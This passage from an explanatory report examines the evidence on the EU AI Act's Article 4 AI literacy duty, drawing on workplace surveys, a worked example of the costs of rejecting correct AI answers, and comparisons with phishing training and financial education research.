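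Friedrich and Kagerl (2026), in *Künstliche Intelligenz in deutschen Betrieben*, report on a survey of German workplaces in 2025, the year the Article 4 duty took effect. Among workplaces using generative AI, slightly more than half neither offered AI training nor planned to. Only about a fifth to a quarter already offered it, according to a chart from the IAB (2026), the employment research institute that runs the survey. Workplaces without training weren't necessarily breaking the law, because Article 4 allows other measures, such as written guidance.

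Kloepfel Consulting describes a survey by Germany's TÜV Association in which 27% of companies had trained employees in AI, twice the earlier share. Almost half of large companies had done so, but far fewer small ones.

The law may have contributed to this growth, but companies were also adopting AI quickly. According to Eurostat figures that Velasco and colleagues cite, the share of EU enterprises with at least ten employees that used AI rose from 13.5% in 2024 to 20% in 2025. If the same proportion of enterprises using AI had trained their staff in both years, the number offering training would have risen by almost half even without the law.

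Employers also can't train people for AI uses they don't know about. The IAB (2026) notes that employees may use AI without their employer's knowledge and cites an estimate that 31% of workers in Germany used AI for their jobs in 2025.

In April 2025, the Dutch data protection authority, Autoriteit Persoonsgegevens, asked organisations about their AI literacy work. Its *Building AI literacy* (2025) reports that many were still at an early stage and that only a small share monitored their progress. The authority assumes that many respondents were ahead of other organisations, so Dutch organisations as a whole had probably made less progress. It planned a targeted survey for 2026.

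### What nobody has measured

There is much less evidence on what employees learn. Velasco and colleagues cite a 2024 review by Lintner, which found that the validated tests of AI literacy were designed for students or the general population. Few had undergone more than basic checks of validity, and none had been tested across cultures. An employer can still write its own quiz, but a high score may be weak evidence of how well someone handles the company's AI system.

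The European Commission has collected examples of more than 40 literacy programmes. Its *AI talent, skills and literacy* states that publishing them implies neither endorsement nor evaluation. An employer looking there for a programme that works would find no tested results.

Velasco and colleagues concluded in August 2026 that there was no published evidence that any AI literacy programme did what Article 4 of the EU AI Act requires. No study appears to have measured whether the law changed how employees rely on AI or reduced their errors. The classroom and workshop trials measured behaviour, but they tested particular lessons on volunteers and pupils, not the effect of requiring employers to act.

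Velasco and colleagues suggest that part of the problem may be that training has the wrong goal. Companies mostly train people to be productive with AI, whereas the law is about whether they understand how it can fail and cause harm. Course sellers also have little reason to test their courses, because the Commission requires no certificate and doesn't treat completing a course as proof of compliance.

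A simple before-and-after study couldn't settle the question. Article 4 took effect across the whole EU at once, leaving no similar EU employers outside it for comparison, and the AI systems themselves improved over the same period. A better test is possible under the amended law, which directs the Commission and national governments to support employers. If a government had too few free training places for all the small companies that wanted one, it could allocate them by lottery and compare how staff at the winning and losing companies handled the same set of right and wrong AI answers.

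Such a study would have to count rejected right answers as well as avoided errors. Suppose a company has 1,000 employees who each get 500 AI answers a year, of which 97% are right. After a course, their acceptance rate falls by 5 percentage points for both right and wrong answers. They avoid 750 errors a year but reject 24,250 more right answers, or about 32 for every error avoided.

Whether the course was worthwhile then depends on what employees do with the doubtful answers. If they spend a minute checking each one, and the checks always work, they avoid 750 errors in about 417 hours, or 33 minutes per error. This saves time overall if a typical error takes two hours to fix. If they instead discard the answers and do each task by hand, which might take 20 minutes, they spend 11 hours per error avoided.

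### Mandatory training against phishing

Employers have years of experience with another kind of mandatory training, which teaches staff to spot phishing emails. These fraudulent messages try to get people to click a link or reveal a password. Ho and colleagues (2025) tested this training in *Understanding the Efficacy of Phishing Training in Practice* by sending ten simulated phishing campaigns over eight months to more than 19,500 employees of UC San Diego Health, a US health system.

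All employees had to take a yearly cybersecurity course. Those who had completed it recently were no better at avoiding the study's fake emails than those who had taken it longer ago. This is evidence against the idea that the course makes people more careful for a while afterwards. However, the timing wasn't random, and the comparison can't rule out a benefit that lasts all year.

The researchers did randomise a second kind of training, which appeared when someone clicked a link in a fake email. Employees assigned it failed later tests only about 1.7 percentage points less often than those who got none. Most people spent a minute or less on the training page. People who completed an interactive lesson did better afterwards, but they may have been more careful to begin with.

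The content of an email affected click rates far more than training did. About 2% of recipients clicked a link to update their Outlook password, while about 31% clicked one about a supposed change to the vacation policy. Similarly, users may miss a wrong AI answer that fits what they hoped to hear, even if they would have noticed a less welcome one.

This phishing training is a useful comparison for AI training because it took place in a real workplace, with busy employees, and the study measured their behaviour. Current AI users may also see few errors, just as most emails aren't phishing. The finding that people barely looked at the lesson probably carries over best, since it doesn't depend on the subject being taught.

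In other respects, phishing is less comparable to AI error. Criminals design phishing emails to fool people and change their methods when people learn to recognise them, whereas most AI errors aren't deliberate. An employee can also avoid a phishing attack by doing nothing, but someone who ignores an AI's answer usually still has to find the right one. AI training is therefore harder in one respect, because it has to teach people what to do next. For the same reason, a good lesson could also be more useful, as with the French pupils who learned to ask follow-up questions.

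### The dispute over financial education

Financial education has been studied for longer, and researchers have disagreed about what the evidence shows. *Financial Literacy, Financial Education, and Downstream Financial Behaviors* (Fernandes, Lynch and Netemeyer, 2014) pooled 201 earlier studies and found that educational programmes explained only 0.1% of the variation in people's financial behaviour. Studies that measured what people knew found a stronger link with behaviour, probably in part because people who know more about money differ from others in many ways.

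Kaiser, Lusardi and colleagues (2022) reached a more favourable conclusion in *Financial education affects financial knowledge and downstream behaviors*. They pooled 76 randomised experiments with over 160,000 people and found that financial education improved knowledge by about 0.2 standard deviations and behaviour by about 0.1.

The two results are closer than they sound. If d is the difference between two equally large groups in standard deviations, then

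share of variation explained = d²/(d² + 4)

An effect of 0.1 standard deviations explains about 0.25% of the variation. Fernandes and colleagues found 0.1%, which corresponds to an effect of about 0.06 standard deviations. The newer estimate is larger, but both are small by the usual standards. An effect of 0.1 could raise the share of people who save regularly from 50% to roughly 54%. A cheap course could be worth taking for that, though it would leave most people's behaviour unchanged.

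The studies also differ on how long the effects last. Fernandes and colleagues found that even courses with many hours of teaching had almost no effect on behaviour 20 months or more later. They proposed "just-in-time" education, given close to the time of the decision it is meant to improve. Kaiser and colleagues found no clear evidence that the benefits fade quickly, but few experiments followed people for that long.

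AI users have more chances to practise than most people who take a course about money. Someone may choose a mortgage only once or twice in a lifetime, but an employee may decide whether to accept an AI's answer many times a day. Regular use could slow forgetting, but it could also let bad habits return, because most unchecked answers turn out to be right. AI systems also change faster than the principles of saving and borrowing, so an employee might remember a lesson that is no longer true.

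Most of this research is about whether education works, not whether requiring it works. An earlier analysis of 126 evaluations by Kaiser and Menkhoff (2017) found tentative signs that financial education was less effective when it was mandatory, possibly because people who choose a course are more interested in it or need it sooner. An AI literacy mandate reaches people who wouldn't have volunteered, including some who need the training most, but they may give it as little attention as the hospital employees gave the phishing lessons.

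Financial knowledge improved about twice as much as financial behaviour, and this gap is the finding most likely to apply to AI. In the AI trials, too, people sometimes learned about a system without using it any better. An employer that evaluates a course only by quizzing staff afterwards would therefore probably overestimate its benefit.

### The case for mandates

A mandate may be worthwhile despite weak evidence for individual lessons, because it can also change what organisations do. Without one, a company may spend too little on training if employees soon leave for competitors, or if AI errors mostly harm its customers rather than the company itself. A legal duty gives managers a reason to set aside money and time. It also makes the organisation responsible, when otherwise everyone might assume someone else was checking.

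The Dutch authority advises organisations to start by listing the AI systems they use, the people who use them and the risks. It also recommends putting someone in charge of progress. Through this work, an employer may discover that staff are using a chatbot for a task that needs a specialist, and can then stop that use or add a check. Better procedures could prevent errors even if no employee learned anything about how language models work.

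The German political foundation Konrad-Adenauer-Stiftung makes a related argument against mandatory training, which is that technical and organisational measures are more effective. It compares training to urging drivers to buy a parking ticket when a barrier at the exit would be safer. A law firm could apply this idea with software that blocks a filing until someone has opened every cited case. The foundation also argues that AI practice is still too unsettled for courses to teach much of lasting use.

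Barriers don't suit every use of AI. A company can list the checks a court filing needs, but not every question an employee might ask a chatbot. Someone also has to know enough about a system's errors to put the barrier in the right place. Velasco and colleagues propose three levels of training for this reason. Everyone would learn the basics, regular users would learn how their systems fail and how to verify the output, and overseers of high-risk systems would learn when to intervene. They advise against certificates until there is a valid way to measure learning, because certificates could encourage employers to buy untested courses.

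Organisations can also discover failure rules much faster than individuals. In the earlier example, 1% of an AI's answers were wrong in the same way, so a user would need 300 answers on average to see three such errors, or 15 weeks at 20 questions a week. A company with 100 such users gets 2,000 answers a week, so its staff would see three of these errors within a day. If they noticed and reported them, one person could work out the rule, send it to everyone, and retest it whenever the system changed. Article 4 doesn't require a reporting system like this, but an employer could include one among its measures.
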